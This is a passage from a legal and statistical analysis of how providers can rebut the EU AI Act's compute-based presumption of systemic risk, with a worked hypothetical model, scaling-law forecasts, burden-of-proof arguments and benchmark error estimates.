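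The case against applying the General Court's high standard to the AI Act also relies on the wording. The Digital Markets Act was already law when the EU adopted the AI Act, and the legislature copied one part of its Article 3(5) without the part that contains "manifestly". The Commission can explain in guidelines how it reads the AI Act, but it can't add a condition to it. The General Court based its standard on both "exceptionally" and "manifestly". If the Court of Justice shares Biondi's doubts about "exceptionally", the standard will depend mainly on "manifestly", which the AI Act lacks. There is also no wider body of case law to support the standard. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance judgment.

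The Digital Markets Act and the AI Act also differ in procedure. Under the Digital Markets Act, the word "manifestly" determines which arguments warrant a market investigation, and the Commission has 45 working days to decide. A rough filter makes sense there because a longer examination can follow. The AI Act has no such second stage and sets no deadline, so the filter would become the final test. The Commission could partly make up for this by using its powers to request information and evaluate models before it rejects a rebuttal. Biondi's reading of "may" lends some support to this approach, though it concerns a different law.

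The two presumptions also differ in strength. TikTok's 125 million users are part of what makes it a gateway, whereas compute is only an indirect sign of capability. Under the guidelines, the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, much as user numbers far above the minimum count against a platform. Giving weight to that margin is reasonable for a model at ten times the threshold, but the margin should count for very little at 1.05 × 10^25 operations.

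However, removing "manifestly" might not help providers. Having to "demonstrate" that a model presents no systemic risks sounds harder than having to "call into question" a presumption, even "manifestly". ByteDance treated the first part of Article 3(5), the part the AI Act copied, as the stricter test. A provider that challenges paragraph 37 could therefore face a harder test than the one the Commission has set.

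The best reading is probably that a provider must show that its model is more likely than not outside the group of most advanced models. This gives "demonstrate" its ordinary meaning, and the provider loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. "Exceptionally" would then describe how often the Commission expects rebuttals to succeed, and would not raise the standard. Still, providers should prepare for the higher standard, since the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

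Suppose the company in the invented dispute had crossed the threshold and filed its 58% score with the notification, and the Commission then obtained a result of 77%. If the company only had to raise doubt, it would win, because two careful tests disagree. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the company would have to persuade the Commission that the company's test was the better measure of the model. If the standard were a high degree of plausibility, the company would almost certainly lose unless it could show what was wrong with the 77% result.

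### Who holds the information

Lawmakers often place the burden of proof on the party that can most easily obtain the evidence. For compute, that is the provider, which has the training logs and the bills. It also knows which test results it chose not to publish. If the Commission bore the burden for models above the threshold, a provider could benefit from keeping poor records or testing its model as little as possible.

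A provider may find it harder to compare its model with others, because it may know little about the leading models beyond their published scores. Competitors rarely publish the full test harness. The AI Office can request information from all providers, so it may know more about the leading models than any single company does.

Splitting the task would be fairer. The provider would supply the evidence about its own model, and the Commission would identify its comparison models and the conditions under which it tested them, with confidential details removed. The provider would still lose if the matter remained uncertain, but it would not have to guess what its model was being compared with. Paragraph 34 could be read to allow this, since a burden of "adducing evidence" can mean a duty to produce some evidence first, which the Commission then has to answer. In the ByteDance case, however,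 the General Court treated nearly identical wording as placing the whole burden of proof on the company.

Below the threshold, the Commission bears the burden of proof but depends on the provider for access. Its power to fine companies that withhold information or refuse access partly solves that problem. That power also makes it harder to argue that the burden should shift to the provider just because the provider knows more.

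### Which mistake costs more

A regulator can mistakenly designate a model that does not qualify or miss one that does. Decision theory offers a simple way to weigh these mistakes, using the probability p that the model qualifies, the loss C1 from a wrong designation and the loss C2 from a missed one.

If the regulator designates, it makes a mistake only when the model doesn't qualify, which has a probability of 1 − p. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it doesn't designate, the mistake occurs when the model does qualify, and the expected cost is p × C2. Designation is the cheaper choice when:

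(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

C1 < p × C1 + p × C2

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

When a wrong designation and a missed one are equally harmful, the threshold for designation is a probability of one half, which matches the more-likely-than-not standard in merger cases. The more harmful a missed designation is relative to a wrong one, the less evidence the regulator needs.

Suppose a wrong designation would cost EUR 20 million in unnecessary evaluations, security work and delays. Suppose also that, if the model is at the frontier, the extra duties would reduce the probability of an EUR 18 billion accident by one percentage point. A missed designation then has an expected cost of 1% of EUR 18 billion, or EUR 180 million. Designating the model has the lower expected cost if the probability that it is at the frontier is above a threshold of 20 / (20 + 180), or 10%.

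If p is 30% on the evidence, the expected cost of designating is EUR 14 million (0.7 × EUR 20 million), and the expected cost of not designating is EUR 54 million (0.3 × EUR 180 million). The rule therefore favours designation even though the model probably doesn't qualify.

The General Court gave no figure for the rebuttal standard, but a demanding one might require a provider to show with 80% probability that its model does not qualify. The model would then keep its status whenever p was above 20%. By the same arithmetic, that standard minimises expected harm only if a missed designation is four times as harmful as a wrong one. A missed designation could well be that harmful, but the Commission has not made that argument in its guidelines.

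The rule also shows why an old compute threshold is a problem. Suppose five models count as the most advanced, and all five exceed 10^25 operations. If eight models exceed that threshold, one chosen at random has about a 63% chance of being among the five. If 40 models exceed it, the chance falls to 12.5%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the presumption is justified only in the first case. With the harms assumed in the example above, it is justified in both, though only narrowly in the second. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, which weakens the case for a demanding rebuttal standard.

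### Objections to using the rule in law

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows C2. In the example, it came from an invented accident and an invented reduction in its probability. If the extra duties reduced that probability by only 0.05 percentage points, C2 would be EUR 9 million, the threshold would rise to 20/29, or about 69%, and the 30% model would not be designated. Both that figure and the one in the example are plausible, and no existing data could settle which is closer to the truth. A regulator that wanted a particular outcome could easily choose numbers that produced it.

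Article 51 makes a model's status depend on what it can do, so the Commission cannot lawfully designate a model that it believes has a 70% chance of not qualifying merely because the mistake would do little harm. A legislature can weigh the harm from mistakes when it decides who should bear the burden of proof and how heavy it should be, but an official deciding an individual case has to apply the standard that the legislature chose.

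Estimating the harm of errors case by case would also lead to unequal treatment. EUR 20 million is a small expense for a large laboratory but could ruin a start-up. If the Commission counted that difference, two equally capable models could receive different statuses because of their owners' finances. If it ignored the difference, it would underestimate the harm that a wrong designation does to a small company. Adding the harm of a wrong designation to the harm of a missed one also hides the fact that the first falls mainly on the provider and the second mainly on the public.

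Part of the uncertainty is about what the law means. The Act sets no margin for a "match", so lawyers could disagree about whether a model qualifies even if they agreed on its true score. Statistical methods can estimate the uncertainty in a test score, but they can't supply the missing legal definition, so p combines uncertainty about the score with uncertainty about the law.

The formula also assumes that the regulator must decide immediately and for good. But a provider can request reassessment of an Annex XIII designation after six months, and the Commission can designate a model that it missed earlier. Wrong and missed designations therefore both do less harm than they would if the first decision were permanent. A missed designation does more harm when anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because a later designation cannot bring back the copies.

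Often the best option is to gather more evidence. In the first example, designating immediately has an expected cost of EUR 14 million. An additional evaluation that cost EUR 1 million and reliably settled whether the model qualifies would reduce the expected cost by EUR 13 million. Real evaluations are less conclusive, but even a fairly good one could be worth paying for. This is a strong reason for the Commission to test a model before rejecting a serious rebuttal, whichever standard of proof the courts eventually adopt.

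## Writing the rebuttal and the later request for reassessment

A provider above the compute threshold normally has one chance to argue that its model should not have systemic-risk status. The rebuttal must accompany the notification, so the provider often has to make its case before the model exists. Recital 112 of the Act also places the provider's case "in the context of that notification".

Suppose a developer approves a plan on 1 March 2027 to train a language model called Heron, with 200 billion parameters, on 19 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.9 × 10^13, or about 2.3 × 10^25, operations. The developer has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission. The developer expects Heron to trail the best models because much of the training data is in smaller European languages and relatively little of it concerns programming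 or science.

### What to file

Providers submit their notifications through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company outside the EU can have its authorised representative do this.

Paragraph 35 of the European Commission's longer guidelines on the scope of the obligations describes what a rebuttal about capabilities should contain. The provider should include the information it has at the time about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, such as measured or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, and it gives examples:

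- The architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples help the Commission to check the compute estimate and find models of similar size.
- The methods of data curation and training can explain why a model gained less ability from its compute than others did. Heron's developer would describe its language data here.
- The kinds of input and output affect which other models make a fair comparison.
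- The expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can take into account at once) show whether the tests resemble the way customers will use the model.

Everything in this second group is optional, but leaving it out is risky because the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. If a developer reports a score without mentioning that customers will be able to run code with the model, it gives the Commission a reason to repeat the test with code execution.

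The guidelines do not call for competitors' results, but a rebuttal under a relative standard needs them. The developer should test the leading models itself under the same conditions where it can, and otherwise explain how the published scores differ from its own. The rebuttal should also cover several fields, including those in which the developer's model does well, because the Commission will notice if a filing about a programming model leaves out programming tests.

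Heron is at 2.3 times the compute threshold, so its developer needs a better explanation than it would for a model just above the threshold. The language data is a reasonable explanation because the developer can document it and the Commission can check it against the training records.

### Forecasting the score of an untrained model

The guidelines mention "scaling analyses" as a basis for forecasts but do not explain them. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small models in the same way as the planned large one, measures how performance improves with compute, and extends the trend. The quantity that behaves most regularly is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Developers commonly describe it with the formula

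L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The developer estimates E, A and α from the small models.

Suppose Heron's developer has trained three small models and estimates E at 1.6.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Loss above 1.6 | Score on a programming benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.000 | 0.400 | 6% |
| 10^23 | 1.920 | 0.320 | 18% |
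| 10^24 | 1.856 | 0.256 | 37% |
| 2.3 × 10^25 (forecast) | 1.789 | 0.189 | 61% |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the floor of 1.6 by 20%. Heron will use 23 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, or 1.36 tenfold increases. Its forecast loss is therefore 0.256 × 0.8^1.36, or 0.189, above the floor.

The Commission wants to know about capabilities, so the developer has to convert this loss into a score. Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so an S-shaped curve usually fits them better than a straight line. If r is the loss above 1.6, the three small models lie close to the curve

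score = 1 / (1 + e^(−15 × (0.22 − r)))

With r = 0.189, the curve gives 61%. The best models on the market score 81% under the same conditions in March 2027, so the developer forecasts a gap of 20 percentage points.

A small error in the trend would not change the forecast much. If the remaining loss fell by 23% instead of 20% per tenfold increase beyond the largest small model, the forecast would rise to about 65%. Training after the main run could matter far more. The small models in the table have had none, but developers often improve a finished model with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. They also give it tools and several attempts at each task. If all this added 15 points, Heron would score 76%, and the gap would shrink to five points. An honest forecast therefore requires applying the planned later training and tools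 to the small models too, or at least allowing for their effect.

Scaling analysis is also weak on tasks that none of the small models can complete. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8^20). At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36%. Success at each step improved gradually, but a developer that recorded only completed attacks would have seen almost no progress until it tested the large model. Recording how many steps each small model completes can reduce this problem.

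In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's results on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But smaller models' results don't always predict a larger model's. On one reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A developer also has an interest in a low forecast. It can lower the forecast through its choice of benchmarks, by tuning the small models badly or by leaving out the tools. The Commission could ask for the forecasts the company used to justify the project to its board or investors, which are likely to be higher. The developer will be more credible if it gives a range, states the test conditions and promises to send the measured results when training ends. For Heron, it might forecast 61% without later training and 65–70% with it.

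That promise may not help if the first forecast was poor. The guidelines neither invite nor forbid later additions to a rebuttal. In the ByteDance case, Advocate General Biondi thought that a platform company had to submit all its evidence with its notification, and the Commission could take the same view here. But it could also request the measured results itself, since it has no deadline for its answer.

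Another difficulty is the date of comparison. The Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", so it will compare Heron with the leading models of March, even though Heron will finish training in August. This makes no difference for Heron, because its developer expects it to trail even the March models. But if a developer expected its model to match March's leading models and trail August's, its rebuttal would probably fail. The Commission's approach is strict, but it removes the need to forecast competitors' unreleased models as well as the developer's own.

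### Which arguments can succeed

| Argument | Commission's position | What the provider must show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is behind the frontier | Admissible | Comparable test results, and preferably a reason why the compute produced less ability | Realistic for a model with a clear gap |
| The model is at the frontier, but its specific characteristics remove systemic risk | Admissible in principle | That no risk within Article 3(65) remains | Poor |
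| Safeguards make the model safe | Not accepted | Nothing the Commission would accept as sufficient | Almost none, unless the EU courts reject the Commission's reading |

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* likewise identifies the first two as the arguments open to a provider that notifies.

The Commission accepts the first argument because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities cannot present systemic risks as the Act defines them, so the provider need not go through possible accidents one by one. However, Article 52(2) fits the second argument better. It covers a model that "meets that requirement" but exceptionally presents no systemic risks. Taken literally, this describes a model that has high-impact capabilities, so a strict reader could doubt whether a provider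 may dispute the capabilities at all. The Commission's reading, which also favours providers, is still the sensible one, because the Act only presumes the capabilities from compute, and a presumption that nobody could rebut would be a fixed rule.

For the second argument, the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines allow a provider to show that its model does not present systemic risks "for other reasons", but they give no example, and a good one is hard to think of. A developer might argue that its model is too expensive to run for harm to spread at scale, which Article 3(65) requires for a risk to be systemic. But prices fall, and someone planning an attack might need only a few answers. A developer whose model leads in translation but does badly in chemistry and programming has a better case, though it could use the same evidence to make the first argument, that the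 model is not at the frontier.

The second argument also requires the provider to show that systemic risks are absent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories examine at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. A provider that admitted frontier capabilities would have to rule out all four, and probably others. Much of that work would be the same risk assessment that systemic-risk status requires. A provider might still include the argument as a fallback, but should keep it separate so that the Commission does not read it as a concession that the model is at the frontier.

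### Whether safeguards should count

Musch, Borrelli and Kerrigan (2024), in *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risks*, assumed that providers could contest the status by pointing to restricted usage or built-in safeguards. Seven months later, the Commission took the opposite position in paragraph 40 of its guidelines. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The safeguards can count towards the provider's duties under Article 55 but don't exempt it from them.

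The best reason for this position is that exempting a model because of its safeguards would end the duties that keep those safeguards working. Suppose a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. If the refusals removed the model's status, the Act would no longer require the developer to test them against new attacks, report serious incidents, or protect the weights from thieves, who could train the refusals away.

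A provider could answer that Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics" and does not exclude safeguards. Article 3(65) also covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm, and good safeguards make some harm less foreseeable. The Commission could exempt a model on the condition that its safeguards stay in place, and require a new notification if they change. But that arrangement would depend on the developer noticing when a safeguard fails. Users can find a way around a filter that hasn't changed, and a developer that has stopped testing may learn of it only after others have.

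The line between a safeguard and a missing capability is less clear than paragraph 40 suggests. A developer might remove certain biology papers from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. This is a mitigation, but the Commission also wants to hear about data curation when it assesses capability. A fair test would be how much work it takes to give the model the missing ability. If a little fine-tuning or access to a search engine is enough, the Commission has good reason to treat the removal as a safeguard. If it takes a large new data set and months of training, the model lacks the capability, and the developer should present this as evidence that the model is behind the frontier in biology. The developer would still have to address programming and every other field in which the model might match the leading models.

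The Commission's position is convincing for refusals, filters and limits on who can use the model, because a developer can reverse these measures quickly and the underlying capability remains. A careful company receives the same status as a careless one with an equally capable model. This may seem unfair, but the careful company has less left to do because its safeguards already meet part of what Article 55 requires.

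### The effects of acceptance and rejection

A rebuttal does not suspend the systemic-risk duties, and in the Commission's view they can begin during training. If Heron trains at a steady pace from 1 April to 1 August 2027, it passes 10^25 operations after about 53 days, on 24 May. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the main training run and expects risk management throughout, though the developer might argue that the Act's definition excludes models still in development.

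Suppose the Commission accepts the rebuttal and informs the developer on 10 September. The systemic-risk duties end that day, after applying for about three and a half months. Acceptance does not cancel the duties retroactively. If the developer failed to report a serious incident in July, it probably still committed a breach, and the Commission could fine it.

If the Commission intends to reject the rebuttal, it must first send the provider a draft decision letter and allow it to comment. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal. Under the guidelines, a provider whose rebuttal was accepted must notify the Commission again if there is, or it learns that there will be, "a substantial change" in any of the facts behind the acceptance. The same applies if it becomes known that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

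The guidelines don't define a substantial change, so a developer should keep a list of the facts the Commission relied on. For Heron, the list would include the language data, the test score and the absence of tools. In December 2027 the developer decides to add reinforcement learning on programming tasks and let the model run code. In trials, Heron's score rises from 64% to 79%. The best models reach 84%, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to five. The developer should notify the Commission before it releases the new version, even though no single change looks large.

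The Commission then has two options. It can turn its acceptance into a rejection, or it can designate Heron under Article 52(4) on the Annex XIII criteria, which an earlier acceptance does not prevent. The choice matters to the developer:

- After a reversal, Heron has the status because of the compute presumption. The developer has to bear the burden of proof, and Article 52 gives it no express right to request reassessment later.
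- After a designation, Heron has the status because of the Commission's own finding. The Commission has to make the case, and the developer can request reassessment after six months.

The Commission can reverse a decision more easily, and the guidelines do not limit reversals to cases where a developer has misled anyone. A provider that loses its rebuttal at the outset also has no right to reassessment. A model that lost in 2027 could keep its status in 2030 even if dozens of better models had appeared by then. The provider could still ask the Commission to reconsider, and the Commission would have a strong reason to agree, because it accepts that the level of high-impact capabilities rises over time. But it has not described a procedure for doing so. This is one of the hardest gaps in Article 52 to justify, since these providers met their duty to notify.

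### Asking for reassessment

Suppose the Commission designates Heron and informs its developer on 3 April 2028. The systemic-risk duties start again that day, and the developer can request reassessment from 3 October. Article 52(5), in the European Commission's edition, requires "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The developer files the request through EU SEND, as it did the notification.

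The Commission "shall take the request into account and may decide to reassess" the model. It must consider the request but does not have to carry out a full reassessment. The Act sets no deadline for either step and does not suspend the duties in the meantime. If the Commission reassesses Heron and maintains the designation on 15 January 2029, the developer has to wait until 15 July to ask again. If the Commission declines to reassess, the Act sets no new waiting period, so the developer could presumably ask again as soon as it had further new reasons.

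The obvious new reason is that other models have improved. At the time of the designation, Heron scored 79% on the programming benchmark and the best models scored 84%. By October 2028 the best models score 95%, while Heron still scores 79%. On a harder benchmark that appeared in July, Heron scores 22% and the leaders 61%. These reasons are objective because others can repeat the tests, and they are new because the better models came out after the designation. Heron itself has not changed, but it doesn't need to, because the standard is relative. If other models' progress could not count, a designated model could never leave the group.

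The developer still has to address the other Annex XIII criteria, because the Commission reassesses a model against all of them. An older model is often cheaper and can gain customers even as its capabilities fall behind. If Heron's registered business users in the EU grew from 9,000 in April to 14,000 in October, it now meets the annex's presumption of a high impact on the market, and the Commission could maintain the designation partly for that reason. Heron's training compute also remains at least 2.3 × 10^25 operations, however good its competitors become.

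A more fundamental objection to relying on the frontier is that Heron can do everything in October that it could do in April, including anything dangerous. The developer could respond that criminals would now choose a better model, and that companies have had time to prepare for what Heron can do. This response is persuasive if the better models are equally easy to misuse, but much less so if they have strong safeguards while anyone can download Heron's weights. The guidelines leave room for this concern, since the Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". A request that discusses only rankings would not address how the risks have evolved.

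Old test results are another weak point. Software that helps a model plan and use tools keeps improving, so an unchanged model can become more capable in practice. The developer should retest Heron with the tools available in October. If its score rises to 90%, the gap to the leaders will again be five points, and the request will probably fail.

A provider whose only complaint is that the first test was wrong is in a much worse position. Suppose the Commission's test files accidentally contained the answers to some of the tasks, which inflated Heron's score. That error already existed on 3 April, so it has not "arisen since the designation decision". Under the guidelines, the provider should also explain why its model "no longer" presents systemic risks, which doesn't fit a model that never presented them. The provider would have to go to court, normally within about two months, so if it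 waits six months for reassessment, it will be too late to sue.

The hardest case is an error that comes to light in August. By then the developer has missed the deadline for going to court, and the Commission could dismiss the error because it is not a new reason for reassessment. The developer could argue that the discovery is new even if the error is not, but the wording favours the Commission. The guidelines let the Commission reopen an acceptance if the provider's information turns out to be incorrect. Providers have no equivalent right when the Commission's information was incorrect, although nothing in Article 52 stops the Commission from correcting its own mistake.

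The developer's best course is to repeat the test without the leaked answers and compare Heron's score with those of today's leading models. If Heron scores 70% and they score 95%, the request is about how Heron compares with them now, and the leaked answers only explain why its April score was higher.

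## Whether a test score proves the capability

A benchmark score is the share of a particular set of questions that a model answered correctly. Systemic-risk status depends more broadly on whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the AI Act has no formula for determining this from benchmark scores. Three outside researchers, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, proposed one for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Their formula combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score and compares it with the score of a reference model.

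The proposal is not law; its editors present it as the researchers' opinion, and the Commission had not adopted it by early December 2026. It is also dated, because its reference model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. By July 2025 the researchers considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic reference models. But the method is precise enough to calculate with, and most objections to it would apply to any successor.

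### How the method combines benchmarks

The researchers recommend six benchmarks but use four in their worked example, which covers 33 models. MMLU-Pro contains ten-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond consists of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour to answer. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests simple programming.

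Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores using principal component analysis, a way of summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. If each model were a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark, the points would form a long, thin cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its first principal component, which they interpret as general capability.

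They first subtract the average score on each benchmark and divide by the spread, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores vary more. The analysis then gives each benchmark a weight. With the scores written as numbers between 0 and 1, the calculation simplifies to

score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

where M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

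An average model among the 33 scores 0, and a perfect model would score 4.90. The threshold is GPT-4o's score of 0.99, which nine of the models reach. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the benchmark results, so the combined score leaves out almost a third of the differences between models.

Running every test on a weak model would waste money, so the researchers suggest a series of cut-offs. If a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, testing stops and nobody assumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The next cut-offs are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. A model that gets past these takes the remaining tests and receives a combined score. The percentages are illustrative. The wording doesn't make clear whether a model drops out if it misses one of the second pair of cut-offs or only if it misses both, and a rule with legal effect would have to. Claude 3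 Opus, for example, scored 44% on GPQA-diamond and 38% on MATH-level-5, so it would take the remaining tests only if a model has to miss both cut-offs to drop out.

### A borderline model

Suppose a model scores 68% on MMLU-Pro, 48% on GPQA-diamond, 55% on MATH-level-5 and 86% on HumanEval. It passes the cut-offs, and its combined score is

2.60 × 0.68 + 3.27 × 0.48 + 2.30 × 0.55 + 1.98 × 0.86 − 5.25 = 1.055

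or about 1.06. That is 0.065 above the threshold. Four more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond would put the model below it.

A margin this small could come from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. With a different 100 questions, either result could easily change by five, so the difference does not reliably show that the second model is better. The standard error measures this sampling error as the typical distance between a score on a random sample of questions and the score on all questions of that kind. For a share p of correct answers to N questions, it is √(p × (1 − p) / N). Multiplying it by the benchmark's weight gives the effect on the combined score.

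| Benchmark | Questions | Model's score | Standard error (percentage points) | Effect on combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 68% | 0.4 | 0.011 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 48% | 3.6 | 0.116 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.031 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 86% | 2.7 | 0.054 |

The benchmarks contain different questions, so their errors are independent and the standard error of the combined score is

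√(0.011² + 0.116² + 0.031² + 0.054²) = 0.13

GPQA-diamond has fewer than 2% of the questions but contributes about three quarters of the variance (the square of the standard error). The model's score exceeds the threshold by only half a standard error. If the errors follow a normal curve, the probability that its true score exceeds the threshold is about 69%. A 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 1.31, roughly from GPT-4o mini's score to Gemini 1.5 Flash's in the worked example.

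The 69% depends on several assumptions:

- The questions are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how badly this can fail. When 100 mathematics problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points. When they were ten versions each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2. If the GPQA-diamond questions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, the 69% would fall to 67%.
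- The normal curve is a good approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations with 100 questions that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%, so it should be tolerable here.
- Nothing was known about the model before the test. A standard error by itself describes what would happen in repeated samples, and a probability about one model also needs a starting belief. Starting from the spread of the 33 models gives 67%.
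- The threshold is exact. GPT-4o's score has an error too, and if the two models had answered different questions, the probability would be 64%. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error of the difference is usually about as large as the error of one model's score, which brings the figure back to about 69%.

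The published weights are rounded, which lowers GPT-4o's score from 0.993 to 0.977. With that lower score as the threshold, the probability would be 72%. Each of these changes alone leaves the probability at roughly two in three, but the Commission would have to publish the unrounded weights.

A two-in-three probability meets some standards of proof but not others. Below the compute threshold, the Commission would succeed under a more-likely-than-not standard but fail if it needed 80%. Above the threshold, the provider bears the burden, and its 31% probability fails under both standards. The provider would win there only if raising a reasonable doubt were enough. Under the error-cost rule, with the harms assumed earlier, even a 10% probability would justify the status.

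To reach 95%, the Commission would need either a combined score of about 1.21 on the same questions or about eleven times as many questions in each benchmark at the same score.

### Why repeated runs leave most of the error

Models answer with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore average three runs on each benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which they run once. Repeated runs measure more precisely how the model does on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond, but they don't show how it would do on 198 different questions.

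Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs each. For N problems and R runs, the variance of the score is

(variance between problems + variance between runs / R) / N

More runs reduce only the second term, which was already small. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. A 14% reduction would lower the borderline model's standard error from 0.132 to 0.114 and raise the probability from 69% to 72%.

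An evaluator who runs 198 questions three times and treats the 594 answers as answers to 594 separate questions will get a standard error that is much too small, which overstates the benefit of repeating the test. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the same mistake with five runs produced intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. A provider should check for this mistake, because sound error estimates are still unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

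Repetition helps more when the evaluator compares two models question by question. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels out. Wang estimates that two models' HumanEval scores normally have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models on each question and averaging over many runs reduces this to between two and four points. If GPT-4o's ability is the real standard, the Commission should therefore retest GPT-4o alongside the disputed model, not just compare the disputed model with a stored score of 0.99.

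### When the fixed test is the legal criterion

Sampling error matters only if the Commission wants to draw conclusions about questions not on the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all questions of that kind. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

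Wang compares the case where the questions are fixed to a driving theory test with published questions. A learner who knows the answers passes, regardless of how they would have done on other questions. If a delegated act presumed high-impact capabilities in any model that scores at least 0.99 on these four benchmarks, a provider could not object that other questions might have given a different result. The only remaining uncertainty in the score would be random variation between runs.

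The table shows how much this matters for the borderline model if runs contribute about a quarter of the variance, as they did for Zhou and colleagues' median model.

| Number of runs | Probability of exceeding 0.99 on all similar questions | Probability of exceeding 0.99 on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 69% | 84% |
| As proposed (one on MMLU-Pro, three on the others) | 71% | 95% |
| Unlimited, with the same average | 72% | Certain |

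The exact figures would differ in practice because Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers less random, while the proposal uses a higher one. But the legal reading matters more than the number of runs, because the same results fall short of an 80% standard on the first reading and easily meet it on the second.

Under the current text, the first reading is more convincing. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by what models can do, and Article 51 treats benchmarks as tools for evaluating those capabilities. No legal act names a test or a passing score. The Commission could point out that the definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, which might mean test results. That word alone is probably not enough to make an unnamed test a legal criterion.

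A fixed test would give providers more certainty and spare the Commission many statistical arguments. But, as with the compute threshold, the Commission could still measure scores precisely after they had stopped tracking capability. Developers would also have an incentive to train models for those particular questions.

### The choice of benchmarks and weights

A provider can contest the score without mentioning statistics by challenging the choice of benchmarks. The borderline model beats GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 but trails it on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, so which model is ahead depends on the benchmarks chosen. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a simpler version of their method that weights all four benchmarks equally. Under that version, the borderline model averages 64.3% and GPT-4o 63.8%.

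| Benchmark left out | Borderline model's average | GPT-4o's average | Model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.0% | 60.6% | Borderline model |
| GPQA-diamond | 69.7% | 70.4% | GPT-4o |
| MATH-level-5 | 67.3% | 69.2% | GPT-4o |
| HumanEval | 57.0% | 55.0% | Borderline model |

The Commission could reply that the ranking as a whole is stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, fewer than 5% of all pairs of models changed order. When they added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to the scores, fewer than 2% did. This is a good reply to a provider whose model is far above the threshold, but a weak one in a close case, because the pairs that change order are mostly neighbours in the ranking.

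Neither side can appeal to an established standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The Commission can best protect itself by choosing the benchmarks before it sees the disputed model's results and explaining the choice.

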